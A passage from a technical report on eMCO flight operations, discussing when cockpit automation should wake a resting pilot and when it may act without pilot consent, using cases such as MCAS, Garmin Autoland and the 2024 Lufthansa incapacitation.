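Several small problems can together justify a call. If a call carries a loss of 4 and three faults each carry an expected loss of 1.5, no single fault justifies the call, but their total of 4.5 does. Horvitz and colleagues propose combining messages in this way. They warn that adding up the messages' values overstates the total when the messages concern the same matter, so three alerts from one failing pump are closer to one reason for a call than to three.

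Nobody has measured these quantities for a flight deck, which weakens the rule. If the loss could be anything from 20 to 2,000, the threshold could be anything from 20 down to 0.2 per cent. The rule is therefore more useful for sorting events before a flight than for calculating during one. When the possible loss includes the aircraft, almost any real probability justifies calling the pilot, and a standing instruction to do so is simpler than a calculation.

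### Choosing the moment

A call that will probably be necessary does not always have to be made immediately. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2016) describes "bounded deferral", in which a device may wait for a good moment to deliver a message but must deliver it before a deadline. Suppose a line of storms will need two pilots in 40 minutes. The sleeping pilot in the earlier invented case needed 25 minutes 40 seconds to return, so the system can wait about 14 minutes before calling, and the storms may weaken in that time. If recovery from sleep takes 35 minutes instead of 20, there is no time to spare and the system should call immediately.

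McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways of timing an interruption. An immediate interruption makes the person switch tasks at once. With a negotiated one, the computer announces that something is waiting and the person decides when to deal with it. With a mediated one, an intermediary picks the time. Scheduled interruptions come at fixed intervals. The 36 participants played a computer game in which they had to save jumping figures, while a matching task kept interrupting them.

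When participants had to switch immediately, they did the matching promptly but made more mistakes. When they could negotiate, they did best at the game but sometimes left the matching late or undone. A fixed schedule led to the fewest switches but also made the matching late. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is best overall, but that immediate interruption is better where even small delays matter. He is careful about applying this elsewhere because the two tasks were unrelated. Tasks in a cockpit usually affect each other. For example, an engine fault changes the fuel plan.

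Negotiation suits a pilot in the lavatory, who can hear over the interphone that a storm is ten minutes away and decide how much to hurry. It doesn't work with a sleeping pilot, because asking would wake them. If a sleeping pilot isn't called immediately, the call can be mediated or scheduled. The remaining pilot or the system can mediate by holding back whatever can wait. The crew can also schedule a time to wake the pilot before a predictable difficulty, such as a stretch of ocean with few airports, early enough for sleep inertia to pass.

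### Withholding true information

Airliners already withhold some fault alerts from pilots who are awake. Many types hold back less urgent alerts during the fast part of the take-off run and the first moments of the climb. These alerts would be accurate, but the pilots cannot use them yet, and an alert about a minor fault could startle a pilot into braking when stopping has become more dangerous than flying. The US rule that defines warnings and cautions also requires designers to prevent alerts that are inappropriate or unnecessary.

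Alert suppression at take-off is only a partial precedent for withholding information from a resting pilot. Suppression at take-off lasts a minute or two, the alert then appears automatically, and the most urgent warnings still come through. A rest can last two and a half hours, which is long enough for a minor fault to become serious. An intelligent system that withholds information from a resting pilot should therefore reassess each item whenever it changes, and save any it is still withholding for the transition briefing. It should still show every alert to the remaining pilot.

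### Which events end an eMCO rest

Rutten and colleagues discuss the events that could occur while one pilot rests, and for many of them they say whether the rest would end. The table sorts these events into three groups. This grouping is an interpretation, as their text has no such list.

| Response | Events |
|---|---|
| Call at once | Unexpected change of speed, heading, altitude or attitude; engine failure; security threat that involves the pilots; suspected fire; loss of cabin pressure |
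| Remaining pilot decides | Storms or other bad weather; newly closed airspace; ill passenger or cabin crew member; complex system fault; fuel leak; message from the cabin or the airline that requires a major decision; radio work that becomes too much for one pilot |
| No call | Routine change of speed or altitude; detour that both pilots agreed on before the rest; collision-avoidance manoeuvre flown by the autopilot; turbulence |

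The researchers do not mention ending the rest for the last two events in the table. However, they expect severe turbulence to add to the remaining pilot's work, and the general rule that a segment ends when the workload becomes too high for one pilot would still apply.

The strict treatment of unexpected deviations makes sense because the autopilot should be on throughout the segment. If the speed drifts, the autopilot has disconnected, failed or received a wrong setting. A failed autopilot is an obvious reason to call the absent pilot, since eMCO depends on it, but a wrong setting is a less clear one. If the remaining pilot mistypes a speed and corrects it within seconds, the probability that a second pilot is needed may be under 2 per cent. But the same slip at four in the morning may be the first sign that the pilot is too tired to be alone. An airline could reasonably tolerate one corrected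 slip and require a call after the second.

The fuel leak seems to be in the wrong group. Rutten and colleagues do not say that a confirmed leak ends the second pilot's rest, but it normally leads to an early landing, which needs both pilots. The second pilot will therefore almost certainly be needed, and should be called as soon as the remaining pilot has confirmed the leak, or earlier.

The researchers give no detailed criteria for ending the segment in six scenarios: messages from the airline; messages from the cabin; planned changes of speed, heading or altitude; hazardous weather ahead; closed airspace; and bad weather the aircraft has already entered. Their reason is that the decision depends on the flight and on the remaining pilot's state.

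No single number would fit every flight. A detour of 80 nautical miles is trivial with three hours of spare fuel but serious with 20 minutes. If the answer also depends on the state of the remaining pilot, someone has to judge that state. The only person in the cockpit is that pilot, who may become less able to recognise the need for help as the need grows.

Rough criteria are possible even without detailed ones. The project's simulator procedures included a list of criteria for ending the segment, and the A320 crews used a closed destination as one. An airline might require the remaining pilot to call the absent one if fewer than two suitable diversion airports remain, if a detour will use more than half the spare fuel, or if one problem has occupied the remaining pilot for ten minutes. These limits are invented, and the right ones would differ between routes. Within them, the remaining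 pilot would use judgement.

### Who should make the call

On long flights with extra pilots, the two at the controls can discuss whether to wake a third. Rutten and colleagues point out that during controlled rest one pilot has to decide alone, as would happen in eMCO. Some airlines may have their own conditions for ending a rest early, but otherwise that pilot has to rely on judgement.

There are good reasons to trust the remaining pilot's judgement about when to call. That pilot has spoken to the cabin crew, has seen how the weather is changing, and knows what the two pilots agreed before the rest. No sensor provides all of this information. But the captains in the A320 experiment hesitated to wake their first officers, and a first officer may find it even harder to wake a captain. At the workshop recorded in Ferraiuolo's minutes, Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA noted that eMCO is not expected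 to change licence requirements, so the pilot left alone could be a first officer with the minimum experience. An overloaded pilot may also not find time to call. In the project's trials, pilots who called early had less work to cope with than those who called late.

People may also misjudge how well they will cope with interruptions. McFarlane asked his participants about their skill and experience in handling interruptions, and their answers did not correlate strongly with their performance. He thinks people most likely cannot report these abilities accurately, though he says the questionnaire may have been poor.

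An invented case shows how a tired pilot can put off a call for too long. At 03:10 a first officer, alone while the captain sleeps in the rest area, notices a small difference between two fuel tanks. There is perhaps a 1 per cent chance that the captain will be needed, so the first officer rightly waits. By 03:20 the difference has grown and the chance is 15 per cent, but waking the captain still feels like an overreaction, and waiting a few more minutes seems harmless. At 03:35 the leak is clear, and the first officer calls. The captain is ready to act at about 04:01, but the aircraft needed to turn back by 03:50. If the first officer had called at 03:20, the captain would have been ready four minutes before the deadline.

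A fixed list of events that require a call would help here, because the first officer would not have to weigh whether to call or feel that calling meant admitting to being out of their depth. Ship captains have long left standing orders on when the officer on watch must call them, usually adding that the officer should call if in doubt. However, a list can't cover every event, and it leads to needless calls when a listed event turns out to be harmless. It also depends on a pilot who is awake enough to notice the event.

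The system could instead estimate the probability itself and decide whether to interrupt. Fatigue and fear of annoying a captain wouldn't affect its decision, and it would have compared the fuel quantities continuously from 03:10. But its estimate would require numbers that nobody has, and it would have little information about a sick passenger or an argument in the cabin. McFarlane also notes that handing interruptions to an intermediary creates the new task of supervising the intermediary. A lone pilot has little attention to spare for this.

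In the best arrangement, the remaining pilot and the system can each call the absent pilot, and neither can block a call that the list requires. The remaining pilot could also call at any time without giving a reason. The system would call for events on the list, if the remaining pilot missed prompts, or if its own estimate passed a threshold. In this last case, it could first announce the call and give the remaining pilot 30 seconds to postpone it, then make the call if there was no response. Acting unless someone objects is risky for an engine shutdown, but it is reasonable here because the worst result is that the absent pilot loses some sleep.

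The remaining pilot should be able to postpone such a call only once, for perhaps ten minutes. Otherwise a tired pilot could keep postponing it.

### What the call should say

A pilot who has just woken up cannot absorb much, so the call should be short and begin with what to do. "Come to the cockpit. Engine failure. Aircraft under control" is enough. The status pages and the transition briefing can give the details later.

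An alarm that always means "return to the cockpit" would be dangerous, because a resting pilot who obeyed it after a loss of cabin pressure could set off without oxygen and collapse on the way. Rutten and colleagues expect the pilot in that situation either to put on an oxygen mask and stay in the rest area until the aircraft has descended, or to walk to the cockpit with a portable mask. The system therefore needs at least two clearly different alarms, and the one for lost pressure should begin with "mask on".

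A pilot in the lavatory most needs to know how soon to return. "Back within five minutes, storm ahead" gives the pilot time to finish, while "Now" means returning immediately. Latorella's experiment showed how easily an interrupted procedure goes wrong, so the remaining pilot should be able to call back whoever is absent with one press and let the system add the reason.

### When nobody answers

The alerting software described by Horvitz and colleagues chooses between channels, such as a small on-screen notice and a loud sound, by weighing how much each would disturb the user against the chance that the alert gets through. For an office worker, a quiet notice can be best because it may inform without disturbing. But a sleeping pilot can't be informed without being woken, so once the crew or the system has decided to call, it should use the most reliable channel available.

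Even a reliable channel can fail. If each attempt has an 80 per cent chance of waking the pilot, and the attempts are independent, all three of three attempts will fail in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Repeated calls over the same interphone are not independent, because they will all fail if it is broken, so each new attempt should use a different channel. The following sequence is invented, with timing based on the earlier rest-area case.

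| Time since the call | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alarm, light and spoken message in the rest area, with a button for the pilot to press |
| 20 seconds | Interphone rings in the rest area |
| 40 seconds | System asks the cabin crew to wake the pilot in person |
| 2 minutes | If nobody has confirmed that the pilot is awake, the remaining pilot plans to continue alone and tells the controllers |
| 3 minutes | If the pilot has answered but is not in the seat, the cabin crew go to look |

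The last step is necessary because a groggy pilot may press the button to answer the call and then fall asleep again, or may be unable to reach the cockpit. In a fire or another emergency that leaves only minutes, the system should take the first three steps at once.

Cargo flights often carry no cabin crew. If the alarm and the interphone both fail on such a flight, only the pilot at the controls could go and wake the sleeping pilot, and that pilot must not leave the controls. A cargo operator would therefore need a second independent alarm in the rest area, and a crew that found either alarm broken before the segment should not start the rest.

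## When the system may act without waiting

Calling an absent pilot is useless if the danger will cause harm before they can answer. The remaining pilot can usually deal with such a danger alone, but if he or she is slow, overloaded or asleep, only the software can act in time.

A system acts without consent when it starts a manoeuvre or changes the aircraft's settings and no pilot on board has agreed to it on that occasion. The pilots may have known for years that it could do so, because a regulator approved the function along with the aircraft, but that approval does not make every use of the function right.

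### Five tests

The system may act alone when there is too little time for a human to respond, the correct action is well defined, the evidence of danger is reliable, a mistake would do limited harm, and a pilot can stop the action.

If a pilot can answer in time, asking has almost no downside and may bring in facts the software lacks. For example, a system that turned on its own to avoid a storm 20 minutes ahead might enter airspace that a controller had just closed, even though the remaining pilot had heard the closure over the radio. How much time is too little depends on who is available, as it does in the time-based definition of flight-critical. Some deadlines are tight even for a full crew. Pilots are supposed to begin a collision-avoidance manoeuvre within five seconds of the command, according to Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003).

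A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, gives an example of a well-defined action that a system could take. The crew of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a terrain warning but did not retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at once. The right action is less clear when smoke comes from an unknown source. Rutten and colleagues explain that a pilot usually looks for the source by isolating part of the electrical or air-conditioning system and watching whether the smoke changes. Software that cut power to the most likely source could disable equipment the crew needed and leave the fire burning.

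Reliable evidence matters more once the pilot no longer checks it. Collision-avoidance equipment occasionally commands an unnecessary manoeuvre, and pilots who are certain that the command is wrong may disregard it. An autopilot that flies every command will carry out the unnecessary manoeuvres too.

Some mistakes do much more harm than others. A needless climb of a few hundred feet may spill drinks, but a needless engine shutdown over an ocean leaves a twin-engine aircraft dependent on its other engine for hours. A system that treated the two alike would either climb too rarely or shut down engines too often.

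Finally, a pilot must be able to end an unwanted manoeuvre by doing what comes naturally, which is to push against it. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected a go-around, the climb that breaks off a landing. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the mode correctly. When he pushed the nose down, the autopilot applied a stronger command to raise it, and the aircraft crashed.

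### How much evidence is enough

The tests on evidence and harm are linked, because a cheap mistake justifies acting on weaker evidence. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L_false the loss from a needless action, and L_miss the loss from a danger that nobody counters. If the action always works and does no harm when needed, then:

expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × L_false

expected loss from not acting = p × L_miss

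Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which gives the threshold:

act if p > L_false ÷ (L_false + L_miss)

Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless climb. The threshold for climbing is then a probability of 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent, that the danger is real, so the system should climb even when the danger is probably not real. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, as they might be when choosing between two airports, the threshold is 50 per cent. The rule for calling an absent pilot is different because the call has a drawback whether or not the pilot turns out to be needed.

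If the system acted at a probability of 0.1 per cent, about 999 of every 1,000 actions would be needless. Needless actions damage trust, as needless calls to an absent pilot do, so L_false should include that damage. If this raises L_false from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent.

L_miss should also include only the loss that acting immediately would prevent. If a pilot in the seat would handle the danger in time in nine out of ten cases, the average loss from waiting is 100 instead of 1,000. With a needless action still causing a loss of 1, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. A signal with a 0.5 per cent chance of being real would justify action when the seat is empty, but not when an alert pilot is in it.

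The engineer Thomas Sheridan and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman used expected values to develop a criterion for whether a human or a machine should respond to a failure. Their method, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), compares how often each misses a real failure and how often each raises a false alarm. It also takes into account how likely a failure is and how much good or harm right and wrong decisions do. The choice depends on these factors, so the method does not favor either in general.

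The following table applies a simplified version to invented figures, with losses of 1 for a needless action and 1,000 for a missed danger. The last two columns give the expected loss per flight segment.

| Who responds | Real dangers missed | False alarms | Danger on 1 segment in 1,000 | Danger on 1 segment in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining pilot | 10% | 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.002 |
| Software | 1% | 2% | 0.030 | 0.020 |
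| Nobody | 100% | None | 1.000 | 0.010 |

The software does best when the danger is fairly common, because it misses so little, but when the danger is rare it does worse than even an empty cockpit. False alarms cause nearly all of its expected loss in the rare case. Reducing them from 2 to 0.1 per cent would cut that loss to about 0.001 and make the software the best of the three. The dangers that could justify letting software act alone on an airliner are rare, so designers should worry about false alarms at least as much as about missed dangers.

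### Engine failure near take-off decision speed

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, applied similar reasoning to a decision that pilots must make in a second or two during take-off. V1 is the highest speed at which the crew can still safely abandon the take-off. If an engine fails below V1, the rule is to stop, and if it fails above V1, to continue, climb and return to land. In that time the pilot has to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and pull back the thrust levers if stopping. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure.

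Inagaki built a probability model that allowed for false alerts, misread situations, hesitation, and the harm from a wrong or late decision. He proved that, under its assumptions, neither the human nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

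Transferring authority to the system produced more accurate decisions than improving the display alone when Inagaki, Takae and Neville Moray tested both in 1999. Inagaki's earlier analysis had suggested that pilots could keep the decision if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of leaving them to interpret an engine alert.

The work concerns take-off, when both pilots are seated, so its numbers do not apply to cruise. But it undermines the principle that a human must always have the final say. The argument for letting the computer decide near V1 is that a pilot may hesitate for a second, and a pilot away from the controls can take minutes to respond.

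Pilots could instead switch on the help when they needed it, but the laboratory studies that Inagaki reviews had mixed results on how well this works. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they could choose when to automate a tracking task. In another, tired participants were less likely to turn automation on, even when they were supposed to. The second finding is more worrying for a pilot who is alone and tired in the early morning.

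### Systems that already act alone

Several systems in service take action before a pilot approves, though they leave different amounts of room for the pilot to respond first.

| System | Trigger | Delay | Action | How a pilot prevents or stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS on fighters | Predicted collision with the ground | Warning first, then action if the pilot does not respond | Pulls away from the ground | Starts a firm recovery first |
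| Autopilot-flown collision avoidance | Command to avoid another aircraft | None | Climbs or descends as commanded | Disconnects the autopilot |
| Garmin's emergency descent | Loss of cabin pressure, or no pilot activity | None for lost pressure, a prompt for inactivity | Descends and levels off | Takes back control from the autopilot |
| Garmin Autoland | Button, erratic flight, or no response after an emergency descent | A check for a response, unless someone pressed the button | Chooses an airport, lands and stops | Presses the autopilot button |

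Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, comes closest to the ideal. Hitting the ground is certainly worse than a needless pull-up, the escape manoeuvre is clear, and the pilot keeps control by responding to the warning. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024) write in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* that the system is in service on the F-16 and F-35. They argue that eMCO aircraft would need it on routes such as one over the Himalayas, where an engine failure could force the aircraft down among the mountains while the only pilot at the controls was incapacitated. The alternative is to ban eMCO on such routes.

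Banning the system from acting without waiting for the pilot would be simpler than deciding when it may. Engineers have tested Auto GCAS on military transports and bombers, but these cannot manoeuvre as sharply as a fighter, and neither can an airliner full of passengers. A less agile aircraft has to start its escape earlier, when the prediction of a crash is less certain and the pilot may still be about to act, so it will probably pull up needlessly more often.

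Automatic collision avoidance is further along. When Inagaki wrote in 2003, the equipment could only issue instructions for pilots to follow, but Airbus now offers an autopilot that flies the manoeuvre itself. Rutten and colleagues assume that every eMCO aircraft will have this function, which leaves the pilot to monitor. They also warn that an unexpected manoeuvre can surprise the pilot and interrupt a task when no colleague is there to help recover. Avoiding a collision justifies that risk, but the system should immediately show what it is doing and why.

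Airbus, Dassault and Garmin all offer automatic emergency descents. AOPA's *Hands off* says that in Garmin's version, a pilot who has not touched anything for some time sees the question "Are you alert?" and the aircraft descends if nobody responds. If the cabin loses pressure, the descent starts without the question. This distinction is sensible because inactivity is weak evidence of trouble in a quiet cruise, while a pressure reading is direct evidence of a danger that will soon stop the pilot from answering.

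Autoland acts most independently, since it also chooses the destination. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that regulators first certified it in 2020 and that it has only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

### The King Air landing in Colorado

That activation took place on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the aircraft's emergency systems engaged automatically. The systems selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew the aircraft there and landed it safely.

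Neither pilot was incapacitated, according to a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The company said the pilots chose to leave the system engaged and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The reasons it gave for their decision included cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" way the emergency systems work.

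Garmin confirmed the landing, but the claim that the crew could have flown the aircraft comes mainly from the operator, which has an interest in presenting its pilots well. Some independent evidence supports the claim. Another pilot told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. A video described in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* shows two people leaving the aircraft unaided and talking to a firefighter. But recordings of the tower frequency contain no human voice from the aircraft, and AOPA could not establish why the crew made no calls there. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reports that the FAA was investigating and that the US National Transportation Safety Board was considering whether to investigate too.

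The pilots could have cancelled the landing at any time, so if the operator's account is right, they consented to it by not pressing a button. But the system could not detect whether the two pilots were unconscious or had chosen to let it land, and it broadcast "pilot incapacitation" either way. The controller treated the aircraft as one without a working radio and closed the airport. ABC News first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, then corrected the story.

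A pilot's silence is therefore poor evidence of either consent or incapacity. An automatic message should report what the sensors have established, such as "cabin pressure lost, no pilot input, landing in 19 minutes", without a diagnosis. A pilot who agrees with the system's plan should be able to confirm it with one press, so that controllers know somebody is watching.

Another problem is that the design is all-or-nothing. A crew might approve the automatic descent but prefer a different airport, or want the system to fly while they handle the radio. On an airliner, pilots should be able to take back one task and leave the rest to the system.

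The landing is weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding in its first emergency.

### Loss of pressure at 35,000 feet

The King Air was at 23,000 feet, where people without supplemental oxygen can function for longer than at an airliner's cruising altitude. At 35,000 feet, they can typically function for 15 to 30 seconds. The following timeline is invented except for that range, and assumes one pilot at the controls, one asleep in a rest area, and a descent of 6,000 feet a minute.

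| Time | Remaining pilot | Sleeping pilot | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hears a bang and feels ear pain | Asleep | Two sensors show a rapid loss of pressure |
| 2 seconds | Reaches for the mask | "Mask on" alarm sounds | Starts the descent |
| 10 seconds | Mask on | Awake, looking for the mask | About 800 feet lower |
| 15 seconds | Checks the descent | May no longer be able to put on a mask | About 1,300 feet lower |
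| 30 seconds | Tells controllers | Unable to act if still without oxygen | About 2,800 feet lower |
| 4 minutes 12 seconds | Flies on at 10,000 feet | Begins to recover if unconscious | Levels off |

Only oxygen can keep people conscious through the first half-minute, because the aircraft is still above 32,000 feet after 30 seconds of automatic descent. But the descent shortens the time that people without oxygen spend in thin air, and it works even if both pilots have passed out. The alarm and the descent should therefore start together.

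A ten-second countdown before the descent would add little to those four minutes, whereas waiting indefinitely for approval would be a serious error. But the countdown would also have little benefit, because a pilot can cancel a mistaken descent just as easily after it has begun. By then the aircraft may be about 1,000 feet lower, which is often the distance to the next flight level in use, so the system should check for traffic below, announce the descent by radio and leave automatic collision avoidance on.

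Suppose a needless descent has a harm score of 10, because it may injure people who are not strapped in, and failing to descend after a real pressure loss has a score of 1,000. The system should then descend if the probability of a real loss is above about 1 per cent. Suppose real losses of this kind happen once in a million flight hours and a single sensor gives a false alarm once in 100,000. About 9 per cent of alarms (one in 11) would then be real, so the system should descend on a single sensor's alarm. But it would make ten needless descents for every necessary one, which no airline would accept. If a second, independent sensor confirmed only one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, about 99 per cent of the alarms it confirmed would be real.

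Even here, the correct action depends on the terrain. The usual target altitude is between 10,000 and 14,000 feet, according to Rutten and colleagues, but parts of the Himalayas are twice that high. The King Air levelled off at 18,000 feet over high ground before continuing down. A system without terrain data might fly into a mountain while descending to an altitude where the passengers can breathe.

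### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly automatic action can go wrong. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. The original version took that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down soon after take-off from Jakarta. Each time the captain raised it with the electric trim, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again because the reading was still too high. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed 157 people.

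MCAS met hardly any of the five tests. It acted on evidence from a single sensor. Its main purpose was to give the aircraft acceptable handling near a stall, which a pilot at the controls would normally have had time to avoid. Each time it pushed the nose down, the movement was limited, but repeated pushes added up with no limit on the total harm.

A way to stop an automatic system is useful only if the pilots know about it and can still fly the aircraft afterwards. Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of switches that cut off the electric trim. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had done so, with an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit. But the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so the crew of flight 610 had to diagnose a system they had not been told about. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim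 wheel. After they restored electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The threshold helps explain the mistake. Boeing had rated an unintended activation as no worse than major in normal flight, assuming that pilots would quickly counter it. Suppose that failing to act near a stall does 10 units of harm. If a needless push does only 1, as Boeing's assumption implies, the system may act once the probability that the aircraft is near a stall reaches 9 per cent. If a needless push can destroy the aircraft and does 1,000, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, a level of certainty that no single sensor of this kind could reliably provide. The formula gives the wrong answer if designers take for granted that a pilot will correct the error, and that assumption is even weaker when the pilot is away from the controls.

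Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can never push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. Intelligent systems need the same limits on total authority and on repetition. After a pilot overrides an action, the system should not restart it because of the same reading alone.

Depressurisation is a difficult exception, because a pilot short of oxygen may cancel a descent that is still necessary. The system could obey the cancellation, keep sounding the alarm and ask the pilot to confirm. If the pilot did not confirm and two sensors still showed low pressure, it would resume the descent. An impaired pilot might confirm anyway, but a system that rejected a clear second order would leave the pilot unable to stop the descent if both sensors were wrong.

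### Choosing an airport and shutting down an engine

Unlike an emergency descent, a diversion has no single right answer. Autoland takes into account weather, terrain, the runway and whether it suits the aircraft, which is enough when nobody would otherwise be flying. An airline crew may also consider medical care, a strike at the airport or a storm that a dispatcher has just mentioned. In the simulator trial where a lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, the crew corrected the choice by working through the facts, options and risks together.

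With equal losses, the threshold formula would let the system choose any airport it considered more likely than not to be the better one. The formula leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the system is 60 per cent sure that airport A is better than airport B, and a wrong choice means a loss of 10. Acting now has an expected loss of 4. If a pilot with five minutes to study the weather would be right 90 per cent of the time, waiting reduces the expected loss from a wrong choice to 1. If each minute of delay adds 0.1, the total is 1.5, so the system should wait.

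If only a pilot in the rest area can decide, and that pilot needs 25 minutes 40 seconds to return, waiting adds nearly 2.6, for a total of about 3.6. This is still slightly better than acting immediately. If each minute of waiting adds 0.2 instead, the total rises above 6, and the system should act without waiting. When the system should stop waiting therefore depends on how quickly the other options are disappearing.

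Preparation can make the choice easier, and Rutten and colleagues want diversion plans ready before an eMCO flight departs. The two pilots could agree, for example, that after an engine failure on a certain stretch of the route, the aircraft will go to a named airport unless the weather there is below a set limit. The system would then be carrying out the pilots' decision. If they had not agreed on a plan, the system might still turn onto a heading that kept both airports within reach, provided the turn was safe and it told the controllers.

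For an engine shutdown, by contrast, the procedure is clear, but a mistake may be irreversible. Rutten and colleagues argue that eMCO aircraft must be able to handle an engine fire on their own, because the situation is critical and incorrect actions cannot be undone. But the risk of an irreversible mistake is equally a reason for caution. It supports automation only if software is less likely than a lone pilot to shut down the wrong engine. That may be true, since pilots can confuse left and right under stress, but crossed wiring or a faulty sensor could cause the software to make the same mistake.

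Automatic shutdown would save little time when an awake pilot is in the seat. The crews in the A320 experiment pushed the fire button about a minute after the fire began, even when the first officer had only just woken. If there is at least that much time to act, the remaining pilot should decide whether to shut down the engine, and the software should check that it is the right one.

Some steps of the drill are also easier for a pilot to undo than others. The system could move a thrust lever to idle after a short prompt if two detectors both indicated a fire, because that step is reversible. It would also have to manage the loss of speed. It should wait for a pilot's approval before cutting off the fuel or releasing the extinguisher. The system should complete the drill on its own only if neither pilot can act and the evidence still points to a fire.

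### Three classes of action

These cases suggest three classes, which a manufacturer could assign to each action before the aircraft enters service.

| Class | When it fits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Seconds to respond, one clear action, strong evidence for the harm at stake, easy to stop | Collision-avoidance manoeuvre; emergency descent after loss of pressure |
| Propose and act after a time limit | Minutes to respond, a clear first step that a pilot can reverse | Turn around a storm within agreed limits; descent after an engine failure |
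| Hold for a pilot | Several reasonable choices, or an action that is hard to undo | Choice of airport; engine shutdown |

Under "act and report", the system should give the reason as well as the action, since a pilot who doesn't know why the aircraft is descending may cancel the descent. The report can be as brief as "Descending, cabin pressure lost", and controllers need the same message.

In the second class, the time limit should depend on how soon the danger arrives, rather than on a standard countdown. After the invented engine failure in cruise, the aircraft has four minutes before it becomes too slow. The system could propose a descent immediately, repeat the proposal after two minutes, and start down after three if nobody has answered. A ten-second countdown would rush the pilot for no benefit. If the pilot refuses, the system should stop the action but keep showing the remaining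 time, because the aircraft will continue to slow down.

Some evidence about the choice between the first two classes comes from another industry. Inagaki and two colleagues used a computer to simulate the response to a broken tube in a nuclear power plant. Letting the operator veto each action within a limited time gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, while acting first and then informing the operator gave the lowest workload. Their operators were mathematical models, so the result only suggests that an opportunity to object also creates work. A lone pilot in an emergency should not have to judge a stream of proposals about harmless steps.

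The system cannot wait indefinitely for a pilot to make a decision. While it waits for someone to choose an airport, for example, the aircraft keeps burning fuel and passing places where it could land. Each decision left to a pilot therefore needs a deadline, set at the last safe moment and calculated from the fuel, the weather and the airports still available. The system should show the deadline to the remaining pilot and call the absent one early enough to meet it. If neither pilot can decide by then, an imperfect choice by the system is better than none.

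## When the remaining pilot is incapacitated or hostile

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flew over Spain for about ten minutes with its captain outside the cockpit and its first officer incapacitated by a seizure. The autopilot stayed on, and none of the 205 people aboard was hurt.

### The Lufthansa flight

The aircraft was flying from Frankfurt to Seville at a cruising altitude of 35,000 feet. The times below, in Universal Time, come from the Spanish Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024).

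| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | Captain leaves for the lavatory and the door closes |
| 10:32:06 | First officer's seizure begins |
| 10:32:15 | First officer inadvertently switches off one of the seven flight control computers |
| 10:32:19 | First officer presses hard on the right rudder pedal |
| 10:34:51 | Controller begins three calls, all unanswered |
| 10:39:27 | Captain first asks to be let in |
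| 10:40:47 | Cabin crew call the cockpit and get no answer |
| 10:41:52 | Captain enters the emergency door code |
| 10:42:04 | Captain enters the cockpit |
| 10:43:51 | Captain asks to descend and divert to Madrid |

A keypad outside the cockpit door accepts two codes. The standard code sounds a chime, and a pilot inside has to release the lock. The captain tried this code five times, at first thinking he had mistyped it or that his colleague was busy. The emergency code makes a more noticeable sound and opens the door after a delay, unless a pilot inside sets a switch to "LOCK". The captain entered this code, and the first officer opened the door by hand before the delay ran out. He was pale, sweating and moving strangely, and later remembered nothing between flying over Zaragoza and receiving first aid.

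The autopilot came close to disconnecting. The first officer pushed the pedal with up to 488 newtons of force, and according to the report, it takes 450 to 500 newtons to push it far enough to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft rolled 5 degrees before the autopilot corrected it. In European occurrence records from 2019 to October 2024, the Spanish commission found three other flights on which a suddenly incapacitated pilot moved the controls. The autopilot disconnected on two of them. Each time, the other pilot was in the cockpit and took over at once.

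Several signs of trouble did not reach anyone who could act on them. The pedal and the switched-off computer both set off alerts, but no one in the cockpit could respond. After three unanswered calls, the controller heard another Lufthansa aircraft contact the next sector and mistook it for the silent one. The captain had no reason to suspect anything until he reached the door.

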